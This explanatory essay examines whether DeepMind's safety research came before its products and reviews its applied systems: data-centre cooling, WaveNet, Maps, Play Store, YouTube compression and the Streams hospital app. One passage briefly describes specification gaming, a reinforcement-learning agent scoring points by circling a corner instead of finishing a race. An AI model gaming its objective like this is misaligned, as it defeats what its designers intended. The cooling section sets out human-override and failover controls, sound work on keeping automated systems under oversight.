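# DeepMind's applied work for Google and the claim that its safety research came before products

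## What is the claim that DeepMind's safety research came before products?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, and it now builds Google's Gemini models under the name Google DeepMind. Hassabis had designed video games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". TIME describes Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, as a progressive activist. The three founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can.

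DeepMind lived on investors' money in its first years. Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, reports that it raised £2m, including £1.4m from the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had sketched a business in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. Accounts differ on whether he had to sell the company. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash. *Book review*, a reader's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company posted on the forum LessWrong, says that money was growing uncomfortably tight and that by late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more. Neither account mentions a paying customer.

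Press reports put the price between $400 million (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014) and $660 million (The Economist's *Don't be evil, genius*). The sale came with conditions. According to Hodson, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind ever built it. Hodson's source was an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it. The Economist gave a milder account at the time, saying the founders had asked Google for an "ethics board" to consider the appropriate use of machine learning in Google's products. The difference matters here because the board Hodson described would oversee a technology that nobody had yet made, not Google's products.

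### What the safety researchers study

DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The program observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts itself to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and repeats the cycle many times. It is not told which action was right. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, compared this to hearing only your grade on a test, without the answers or the reasons. In December 2013 DeepMind published a paper on a program that learned seven Atari games this way, working only from what appeared on the screen. It outperformed an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

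What such a system learns depends heavily on the reward. If programmers want a program to finish a racing game but reward it for points, it may learn to circle one corner where it can collect points forever, and never finish. This is a specification problem, in which the stated objective differs from what the designers want. In a robustness problem, the objective is right but the system fails under new, rare or hostile conditions. For example, a program might drive well on every track it trained on but crash on the first wet one. Learning by trial and error is also a problem outside games because some errors are too harmful to make even once. Researchers call the attempt to learn without making such errors safe exploration.

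A safety team looks for failures of these kinds and ways to prevent them. Jan Leike, who joined DeepMind's team in 2016, had described his interests on his website, and Business Insider reprinted them. He asked "How do we design or learn a good objective function?" and how to avoid "degenerate solutions" to it, meaning behaviour that earns a high score but defeats the function's intended purpose. He described such problems as "orthogonal to capability", which means roughly that making a system more skilful does not solve them.

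The safety work has broadened considerably since then. The list Legg gave Patel in 2023 included interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), tests for dangerous capabilities, and work on institutions and governance. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the hard part had become implementation. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others. Shah's colleagues also test each model before launch for present-day harms such as inciting violence, and the company holds the model back if the results are bad enough. Much of this is plainly product work, but the claim about DeepMind concerns a much earlier period.

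### The claim and its use

Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. DeepMind employed people to work on AI safety before it had a product.
2. Product demand, which is pressure on researchers to solve a problem because a product that is sold or deployed needs the solution, cannot explain hiring that came before any product.
3. So product demand does not explain why DeepMind took on its first safety researchers.

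A "pre-product" laboratory has no product of its own on the market. Analysts use the term as shorthand when discussing DeepMind, but people inside the company have made the point in other words. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he arrived, and added, "They didn't need to have it." Legg told Patel that "as the first AGI company, we always had an AGI safety group". The Economist's *Google's hippocampus* (2016) counted DeepMind among the zero-revenue projects that Google's profits had allowed it to support before the reorganisation that created Alphabet, Google's parent company. Having no revenue is not quite the same as having no product, because a laboratory with nothing on the market can still earn revenue, for instance by charging other companies in its own group, as DeepMind later did.

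If companies studied safety only when a product needed it, their researchers would work on faults that customers notice and neglect the risks of systems that do not exist yet. DeepMind is the obvious counterexample, because it paid for research on future machines when it had nothing to sell. Shah made much the same point when Wiblin asked whether the difficulty of changing Gemini would make it hard to respond quickly to new safety concerns. Shah partly agreed, but said that the team's long existence, and the company's funding of it when it did not need to, were evidence that the company's leaders "definitely do care".

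The argument doesn't support that last step. Ruling out product demand rules out only one motive for hiring safety researchers. A company might also hire them because its founders are frightened of what they are building, because the people it wants to recruit expect it, or because it hopes to look responsible to a buyer or a government. There is decent evidence that DeepMind's founders were afraid, but the absence of a product isn't part of that evidence. Shah also didn't see the early years himself. He has worked on AI safety since 2017, and by his own account the team existed long before he joined.

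A more awkward objection is that companies also hire for products they intend to make. *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (Collins, 2014) quotes DeepMind's website at the time of the sale: "Our first commercial applications are in simulations, e-commerce and games". Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) listed the same three fields and noted that the company had not disclosed details. But Bengio told MIT Technology Review that DeepMind's researchers had "not yet released a product", and The Economist wrote that the company had yet to announce one. Most likely, DeepMind had commercial plans and perhaps some work under way, but nothing on the market.

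The plans do little to support the rival explanation, though. It is hard to see why a company building an online shop or a video game in 2013 would have needed a specialist in the dangers of superhuman machines. A games company might need someone to stop its characters misbehaving, but that job requires different expertise. After the sale, DeepMind was also under less pressure to earn money than most start-ups. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue.

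### The order of events

Whether safety really came first depends on a handful of dates, and some of them are soft.

Legg was concerned about safety before the company was founded. On 31 October 2009 he lectured to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and Wood (2009) wrote up the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. The last of Legg's 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. He assumed that by then powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have algorithms that explained and reproduced deep learning networks and would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGI, and some would get access to the largest supercomputers of the day. But nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a machine friendly to people. Wood's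 report is good evidence of what one founder believed a year before DeepMind existed, when he had no product to defend, but it is not evidence that anyone was being paid to work on the problem.

The main source for that is Legg's memory. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire "back in 2013 or so". The man had already published on AGI safety, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. If the date is right, DeepMind hired him before or around its sale to Google and well before it built any systems for Google.

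This is a recollection from ten years after the event, qualified with "or so", by someone with an interest in the answer. It is also hard to reconcile with Legg's statement in the same interview that DeepMind "always" had a safety group, since the company was about three years old by 2013 and he is describing its first safety hire. Before that hire, the group can have been little more than Legg and any colleagues he could interest in the subject. Still, the detail about the part-time contract makes the account more credible, because it is unflattering, and so unlikely to be invented, and it fits a field that had no market yet.

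In 2016 DeepMind's applied work and its safety research appeared in public within months of each other. In February DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman. According to Hodson, the division was to earn a performance-based fee for software that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. In June Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, among the first safety papers with a DeepMind author. In July DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres. In November Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's AI safety group. The reporter could not establish when DeepMind had formed the group, and the company did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The reporter also wrote that DeepMind's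 algorithms had already helped Google reduce its electricity bill.

The press coverage does not show that DeepMind's applied work came before its safety research, although it reported the cooling system in July and the safety group in November. November is when a journalist noticed three new members. Krakovna's announcement that she had "just joined" the group suggests that it already existed, though it does not show how long it had. The June paper also came out before the cooling announcement, if only by weeks. But these dates are a poor guide to when either kind of work began. Engineers must have been building the cooling system for some time before July, and Orseau and Armstrong must have been working on their paper before June.

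The new recruits' backgrounds suggest that they did not come to safety research through work on data centres. Krakovna, who joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks to humanity's survival. She told the institute that as a graduate student she had become convinced of the importance of the long-term future and of AI safety. Leike was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led. Ortega had a more conventional background, with a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and work on the mathematics of decision-making. These backgrounds help explain why the researchers wanted the jobs more than why DeepMind was willing to pay for them.

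It may, however, explain the timing. Legg remembers that people willing to work on AGI safety were very hard to hire in the early days. As late as March 2018, Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that DeepMind's technical AI safety team would love to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, and that this was the kind of talent the field lacked most. If the team grew whenever a suitable person became available, the three arrivals in the autumn after the cooling announcement need not have been connected with it.

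On this evidence, DeepMind probably had one part-time safety researcher before it deployed its first systems, but the evidence does not show that it had a safety team of any size by then. How much the order matters depends on what counts as a product, because software that runs in Google's data centres is in use and somebody depends on it, even though DeepMind never put it on sale.

This raises two questions. The first is whether DeepMind's applied work, which adapted its research for Google's services and for outside bodies such as hospitals, makes it misleading to call the laboratory pre-product. The second is whether that work shaped what the safety researchers studied. A team that exists because of a founder's fears can still take its research problems from the systems its colleagues are building.

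## How did DeepMind's system cool Google's data centres, and what did it save?

The cooling software that DeepMind announced in July 2016 was one of its first systems to be used at Google. A data centre is a building full of computers called servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Pumps carry the heat away in water, and cooling towers release it into the outside air. In warm weather the towers aren't enough, so operators also run chillers, which work like very large refrigerators. Operators decide how many of these machines to run and set targets for them, such as the temperature of the water leaving a tower. The combination that uses the least energy changes with the weather and the servers' workload, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all.

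### What Google had before DeepMind

Engineers judge a data centre's energy efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1, all the energy would go to the computers. At 1.12, every 100 units of energy used for computing require another 12 for everything else, and that 0.12 is the overhead. Cooling is only part of the overhead. Google's page of quarterly PUE figures, *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, also includes electrical losses, water treatment, offices, and staff cafeterias and gyms.

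Google's average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data-centre team, attributed the fall to good engineering practice and noted that progress was slowing. He trained a neural network, which is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until its outputs match known examples. It predicted PUE from 19 inputs, including the servers' load, the weather and the number of chillers running. Trained on about two years of readings taken every five minutes, it was off by only 0.004 on average.

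Operators can test a change on such a model before making it at the plant. For example, the model predicted that letting the cooling water run 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google's engineers tried this for three weeks and got roughly that result, but only when the towers were cooling without the chillers.

Joe Kava, who ran Google's data centres, announced the work that May in *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014). He wrote that Gao had begun the model as a "20 percent project", in time that Google let employees spend outside their official jobs. Kava's team had already used it to adjust the cooling at a site where some servers were offline. He did not mention DeepMind, which Google had bought four months earlier. *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE 8* (O'Hara, 2014) reported on a talk that Kava and Gao gave that autumn. By then Google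 put the savings at 8% to 25% of the energy used for cooling, with an average of 15%. The software only advised the engineers who ran the plant.

### The 2016 system

DeepMind's researchers joined this effort only in the few months before the announcement, according to Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Richard Evans worked at DeepMind and Gao was still at Google. Their system worked in four steps:

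1. They collected past readings from thousands of sensors, covering temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints (the targets that operators give the machines).
2. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on these records to predict the average future PUE. An ensemble is a group of networks that all learn the same task, so that their predictions can be compared or combined.
3. They trained two more ensembles to predict the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour. These simulated each recommendation to check that it would not push the plant past its operating limits.
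4. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

The third step is needed because PUE alone is a poor objective. The easiest way to lower PUE is to cool less, but too little cooling would overheat the servers. The engineers handled this small specification problem by adding limits to the objective.

Accounts differ on whether the 2016 system controlled the cooling directly. In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), a Bloomberg report, Hassabis said that it "controls about 120 variables" and used a technique similar to the one in DeepMind's Atari programs. But Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that the 2016 version made recommendations, which people then implemented. Their account is probably the accurate one, since they were explaining what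 had changed since then. The Atari comparison is also loose, because the Atari programs learned by trial and error, while the networks that Evans and Gao describe learned from records of the plant's past operation.

### What the 40% and 15% figures mean

Evans and Gao tested the system on one live data centre, switching its recommendations on and off. Their chart of a typical day shows PUE dropping sharply when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. They reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. PUE overhead fell by less, 15%, because it also includes electrical losses and other things that better cooling can't reduce. These figures imply that cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead at that site (0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375).

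Neither figure is a cut in the data centre's total energy use. Evans and Gao did not give the site's PUE, but Google's average at the time was 1.12. At that level:

- Computing takes 100 units of energy and overhead takes 12, so the total is 112.
- Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units. The total falls to 110.2, which is a PUE of 1.102.
- The saving is 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6%.

Reporters often confused these savings with cuts in total energy use. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% cut in overall energy use. Priestley, in *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling*, quoted a projected 15% cut for the entire fleet of data centres, and Hodson wrote that DeepMind claimed to have cut Google's energy bill by 40%. Cuts of this size are impossible at a PUE of 1.12, because eliminating all overhead, including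 cooling, lighting and electrical losses, would save less than 11% of the total. DeepMind's headline about a "cooling bill" may have added to the confusion. Google published the same text under the clearer title *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the system had cut power use in the data centres by "several percentage points", but a 15% cut in overhead would have saved only 2.6% even at Google's Singapore campus, which had the highest twelve-month PUE of any campus that quarter, at 1.21. He may have been speaking loosely, or thinking of a less efficient building or a hot spell.

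The financial savings were modest too. Data Center Knowledge put Google's electricity use in 2014 at about 4.4 million megawatt-hours and typical American prices at $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour. If every site had cut its electricity use by 1.6%, Google would have saved roughly $1.8 million to $2.8 million a year. This fits VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), which reported that Kava expected savings of "millions of dollars". The Bloomberg report had suggested that a 10% saving could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, but on its own figures that would be $11 million to $18 million a year.

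A less efficient operator would have more to gain. Google gives the industry's average PUE as 1.56, and at that level a 15% cut in overhead saves about 5.4% of a data centre's total energy use.

### The 2018 system

Google's operators prompted the next version by asking for similar savings without the manual work. They told the developers that they had learned useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. This was product demand, since it came from people using a deployed system. The change also required more safety engineering, because operators would no longer vet each action before it took effect.

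In the new system, software running in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks the instructions and carries them out.

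Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep this process safe. They fall into three groups according to what they guard against.

| Guards against | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a bad action | Uncertainty estimation | The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence |
| | Two-layer verification | The cloud software checks actions against limits that the operators set, and the local system checks them again against its own |
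| Missing a fault while the AI is in control | Continuous monitoring | The system watches for any breach of the safety constraints |
| | Constant communication | The cloud software and the plant stay in contact throughout |
| Failing to take control back safely | Automatic failover | A breach of the constraints switches the plant to a neutral state |
| | Smooth transfer | The switch avoids sudden changes to the plant |
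| | Rules and heuristics | Conventional automation takes over when the AI stops |
| | Human override | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence |

Gamble and Gao say the most important point is that operators can leave AI control. They do not report how often anyone did so or how often the plant failed over, so their list is better evidence of what the designers worried about than of how well the protections worked.

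They measured the savings in kilowatts per ton, the power the plant needs for each ton of cooling. A ton here is a rate of removing heat, about 3.5 kilowatts. The system used 12% less power per ton at launch than the plant had before AI control, and around 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao had confined it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

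The 30% and the 40% from 2016 were measured differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the system had got worse. The 40% came from switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30% came from comparing several months of AI control with the past. The 30% is also a cut in cooling energy only. If cooling was again a little over a third of the overhead, then at a PUE of 1.11 that cut would save about 1.1% of the data centre's total energy use.

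Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million in the same period. That is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as the weather or equipment repairs. Their chart also plots a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been running for less than a year, and they don't explain how they filled in the earlier months.

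### The dispute over credit

Hodson reported that some insiders thought DeepMind's boasts about cooling were overblown. One Google employee told him DeepMind wanted "some PR" so it could say it was worth something to Alphabet. Hodson added that Google had been using algorithms to optimise its data centres long before DeepMind existed.

The documents from 2014 support a weaker version of this claim. Google had a working machine-learning model, and savings from it, before DeepMind's researchers took part. But DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Gao credited the improvements of those early years to measures such as containing hot air, not to learning algorithms. Evans and Gao also acknowledged that Google had begun applying machine learning to its data centres two years before they wrote, and said that DeepMind had made the system significantly more useful.

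The published figures don't show how much DeepMind added to the savings from Gao's model. Gao's model had saved 15% of cooling energy on average, while the joint system's 40% saving came from one site. Evans and Gao also didn't explain how the operators ran the plant when the recommendations were off. The 40% came on top of the earlier savings if the operators were still applying what they had learned from Gao's model, but it includes some of those savings if they had gone back to older habits. A test comparing no model, Gao's model and the joint system would have settled the question.

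Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how they did it. Two years later, Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) said that much of the data was still unpublished. When DeepMind's researchers referred to the data-centre system in a 2022 paper, they cited the 2018 blog post.

Google's PUE figures provide a rough outside check on DeepMind's claims. The fleet's twelve-month average was 1.12 in every quarter from the end of 2012 to the third quarter of 2017, so neither Gao's model nor the 2016 system made a visible difference to it. The average fell to 1.11 at the end of 2017, shortly after AI control began, and to 1.10 at the end of 2019. A 15% cut in overhead at every site would have produced about that change, but so would a few efficient new buildings. Because the figures are rounded to two decimal places, a tiny improvement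 can also appear as a drop of 0.01. The figures are compatible with DeepMind's claims but do little to confirm them.

The credit is also hard to divide between the two companies because the main engineer, Gao, worked for both. Google's version of the 2018 announcement, signed by Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), lists him as a DeepMind employee. The unnamed employee may well have been right that DeepMind wanted publicity, but that is not evidence against the savings. The on-and-off test is decent evidence that the 2016 system saved energy at one site, and the operators' request for an automatic version suggests that they found it useful.

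### A fairer test, in other people's buildings

The best published test of this approach took place outside Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to control the chiller plants at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They describe their algorithm as similar to the one for Google's data centres, so the paper is the closest thing to a technical account of the 2018 system.

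Every five minutes the software generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect fixed limits on the controls. An ensemble of networks then predicts the energy each would use, along with 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds, such as water temperatures. An action survives only if

*m* + *αs* ≤ *u*

for each of these quantities, where *m* is the ensemble's average prediction, *s* is how much the networks disagree, *u* is the limit and *α* sets how cautious to be. Disagreement therefore counts against an action, even one whose average prediction looks safe. From what is left, the software usually picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it does the reverse and favours actions the networks disagree about, because trying them produces informative data. It still tries only actions that have passed the safety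 filter.

At first, the networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the building's load and ignored the actions taken, because Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules and had made nearly the same choices all year. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing actions. Luo and colleagues fixed this partly by cutting the inputs from 176 readings to 50, and partly by training only on data from periods when the AI had been in control, although they had ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

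Setting the limits was also difficult. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, and at times the software had no permitted action. The researchers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

For about three months at each site, the AI and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the AI, the plant used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the limits about as often as it did under Trane's rules. The AI did best in cool weather and at low loads, when the machines had capacity to spare. One way it saved energy was by running the cooling towers harder to get colder water, which used more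 power in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

These savings are well below 30%, but the system was compared with rules that Trane had tuned before the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect that an average plant would save more. The savings at one site also grew during the trial, as they had in Google's data centres. The researchers suggested better training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as causes. The last two could also have contributed to the rise that Gamble and Gao reported.

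It is unclear whether AI still controls the cooling in Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues referred to the data-centre algorithm in 2022 and did not suggest that Google had retired it. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) attribute savings to more efficient hardware and software and to clean energy, and do not mention AI control of cooling. But the highlights are only a summary, and could easily omit a control system that had become routine.

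## What else did DeepMind put into use, from WaveNet to hospital software?

Millions of people have heard speech generated by WaveNet, a DeepMind program. DeepMind published it in September 2016, two months after announcing its cooling software for Google's data centres. Google put a much faster version into its voice assistant in October 2017.

### How WaveNet generates speech

Most speech software of the time cut an actor's recordings into tiny pieces and joined them into new sentences, a method called concatenative synthesis. In the blog post *WaveNet*, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) noted that changing such a voice, for example to add a new emphasis or emotion, required a new set of recordings. The main alternative, parametric synthesis, generated the sound from a model of speech, which made the voice easier to change but usually less natural.

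WaveNet builds the sound wave itself. Digital audio is a long list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the wave at one instant, and the first WaveNet produced 16,000 of them for every second of speech. In the research paper, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, wrote the probability of a whole recording as a product with one factor for each sample:

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

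The vertical bar means "given", so each sample depends on the ones before it. To speak, the program repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in the samples so far, along with the pitch and the speech sounds that the text calls for.
2. It gives a probability to each of 256 possible values for the next sample.
3. The program draws one value at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds that value to the list and starts again.

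In practice, WaveNet's speech version looked back only 240 milliseconds, or about 3,800 samples. Even that would take a very deep network if each layer combined only neighbouring samples, so WaveNet's layers skip samples. The spacing doubles from one layer to the next (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), which lets ten layers cover 1,024 samples. Because this span was so short, the voice sometimes stressed the wrong words when the researchers left out the pitch information, which came from a separate model.

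Listeners rated how natural the speech sounded, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In US English, WaveNet scored 4.21, against 3.86 for Google's concatenative system, 3.67 for its parametric one and 4.55 for a human speaker. In Mandarin, it scored 4.08, against 3.79 for the better of Google's two systems and 4.21 for a human. The researchers had trained WaveNet on the same recordings that Google used for its own voices, so differences in the recordings don't explain its higher scores.

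### Why it was too slow, and how DeepMind sped it up

WaveNet was fast to train because the recordings already existed and the network could practise predicting every sample at once, but it was slow to generate speech because it had to finish each sample before starting the next. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a speed of 172 samples a second on a single graphics processor. The researchers had by then raised the sound quality to 24,000 samples per second of speech, so one second of speech would have taken about 140 seconds to produce, which was too slow for a voice assistant.

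Their solution was to train a second network, the "student", to imitate a finished WaveNet, the "teacher". The student starts from random noise, with one random number *z* for each sample, and computes the sample as

*x* = *z* × *s* + *m*

where the network works out the scale *s* and the shift *m* from the random numbers for earlier samples. It never needs the earlier samples themselves. Since the program can draw all the random numbers at the start, it can then compute the whole stretch of sound at once. The final version passed the sound through several such networks in turn.

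The student learns by generating audio, which the teacher then scores for how probable it is. But high probability alone is a bad target. The most probable waveform is nearly silent, for much the same reason that the most likely value at every instant of a steady hiss is zero, although a string of zeros sounds nothing like a hiss. The researchers therefore had training minimise

*H*(student, teacher) − *H*(student)

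The first term is large when the teacher assigns the student's audio a low probability. The second measures how varied the student's output is, and subtracting it rewards variety. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's exactly.

In a later post, *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017) explained that the student still whispered unless they added a term comparing its loudness at different frequencies with that of human speech. They also added terms to discourage bad pronunciation and reduce noise. When the student was trained with all three terms, listeners preferred it in 65% of comparisons with the concatenative system and preferred the concatenative system in 9%.

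The whispering was a specification problem in miniature, and an easy one, because anybody listening could hear that something was wrong.

The student generated over 500,000 samples a second on the same processor, about 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave it 4.41, the same score as the teacher, against 4.19 for the concatenative system. This is good evidence that the extra speed did not reduce quality. The rise from 4.21 in 2016 to 4.41 is harder to interpret, because van den Oord and colleagues credited it to finer audio but had also trained on 65 hours of recordings instead of 25. The concatenative system's score also rose, and WaveNet's lead over it shrank from 0.35 to 0.22.

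### The launch in Google Assistant

Van den Oord and Walters announced new US English and Japanese voices on 4 October 2017 in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*. They compared each voice with the best system that did not use WaveNet.

| Voice | Hours of recordings | Score before | Score with WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English I | 65 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| US English II | 21 | 4.09 | 4.31 |
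| US English, third party | 9 | 3.42 | 3.97 |
| Japanese | 28 | 4.07 | 4.24 |

Human speech scored 4.67, so WaveNet closed about a third of the remaining gap for the first English voice. The voice with the fewest recordings improved the most, probably because one network could learn from several speakers together.

In March 2018, Google also began selling WaveNet voices to outside developers through its Cloud Text-to-Speech service, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches More Realistic Text-To-Speech Service Powered By DeepMind's AI*.

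WaveNet shows that product demand could steer DeepMind's research. The original design grew out of the laboratory's earlier work on generating images one pixel at a time, but DeepMind developed Parallel WaveNet because Google's assistant had to respond in milliseconds. The product required speed and sound quality, though, and the researchers treated the model's tendency to whisper as an obstacle to good speech, not as a question about AI safety.

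### Phones, wind farms, maps and video

DeepMind's other work for Google was less famous, and its published results are uneven.

In May 2018, DeepMind announced two features for Android phones (DeepMind, 2018). Adaptive Battery predicts which apps the owner will open in the next few hours, so that the phone can use less power keeping the others up to date. Adaptive Brightness learns how the owner sets the screen's brightness in different light. DeepMind gave no percentages for either. According to Android Authority's *Google tackles battery life, brightness with Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness*, Google's Dave Burke said that the battery feature cut the number of times apps woke the phone's processor by 30%, which doesn't mean that the battery lasts 30% longer.

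In 2018 DeepMind and Google also began forecasting the output of 700 megawatts of wind power in the central United States. The system predicts output 36 hours ahead from weather forecasts and turbine records, then recommends how much electricity to promise the grid for each hour of the following day. Witherspoon and Fadrhonc (2019), in *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy*, reported that this raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20%. They compared it with making no promises at all, so the figure includes the benefit of scheduling deliveries by any method and doesn't show how much better DeepMind's forecasts were than ordinary ones. The energy company Engie later planned to use the system on 13 wind farms in Germany, according to *Wind in the Forecast*.

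The Play Store, where Android users download apps, made recommendations with a system that learned from past installations. The system favoured apps that the store had already shown often, because people can install only what they see. DeepMind's *Advanced machine learning helps Play Store users discover personalised apps* (2019) describes a correction that gives more weight to apps that a high proportion of viewers install. It also describes a model that learns from pairs of apps shown together, assuming that the one the user installed was more relevant, and another that raises one main measure while keeping others above set levels. DeepMind reported significant improvements but published no figures for them.

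DeepMind worked on predicted arrival times for Google Maps. Google had been using a simple statistical model that predicted the time for each short piece of road separately. The new system treats a group of connected pieces as a network and passes information between neighbours, so a jam on a side street can affect the forecast for the main road. Lange and Perez (2020), in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*, reported improvements of 51% in Taichung and 43% in Sydney. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, explain that they counted trips on which the error exceeded a threshold, so these percentages do not mean that the average error halved. Google's predictions were already accurate for over 97% of trips. If 3% of a city's trips had bad estimates, a 50% cut would fix 1.5 trips in every 100.

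As with WaveNet, developing the Maps system as a product raised a technical problem for the researchers. The main obstacle to launch was that versions saved at different points in training gave noticeably different predictions. Academic researchers can often discard the poor versions, but with millions of users, small inconsistencies added up. The team steadied the training with a technique borrowed from reinforcement learning that adjusts how quickly the network changes as it learns.

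YouTube's video compression came last, in February 2022. It used MuZero, a reinforcement learning program that had mastered chess, Go and Atari games. For each frame of a video, MuZero picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it, and it has to keep the whole video under a size limit while losing as little quality as possible. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, first tried the usual method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for exceeding the limit. No single penalty suited every video. They replaced it with a contest between the program and its own past average on the same video:

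- If both the new attempt and the past average are within the limit, the program earns +1 for better quality and −1 for worse.
- If either exceeds the limit, it earns +1 for a smaller excess than before and −1 for a larger one.

This taught the program to stay within the limit first and improve quality second. It cut the size of 3,062 five-second test clips by an average of 6.28% at the same measured quality. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a 4% saving on YouTube itself, where the system was running on a portion of live traffic. One of the researchers told Fortune (2022) that this portion included most of YouTube's videos.

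### Streams, the hospital app

All these systems improved something Google already ran, but DeepMind made the Streams app for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Doctors at the Royal Free London, an NHS trust that runs hospitals, approached the company, and work began in July 2015, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The app checks patients' test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function, and alerts the right clinician by phone. The Royal Free London introduced it in January 2017 and said nurses reported saving around two hours a day. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether more patients survived.

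Streams was DeepMind's own deployed product, and users depended on it, but it was not an AI product. A DeepMind representative told Quartz that it used no AI techniques, after a member of the company's review panel had apparently suggested that it did. The panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, thought DeepMind had originally meant to apply its technology to NHS services but stepped back when it discovered the state of the data.

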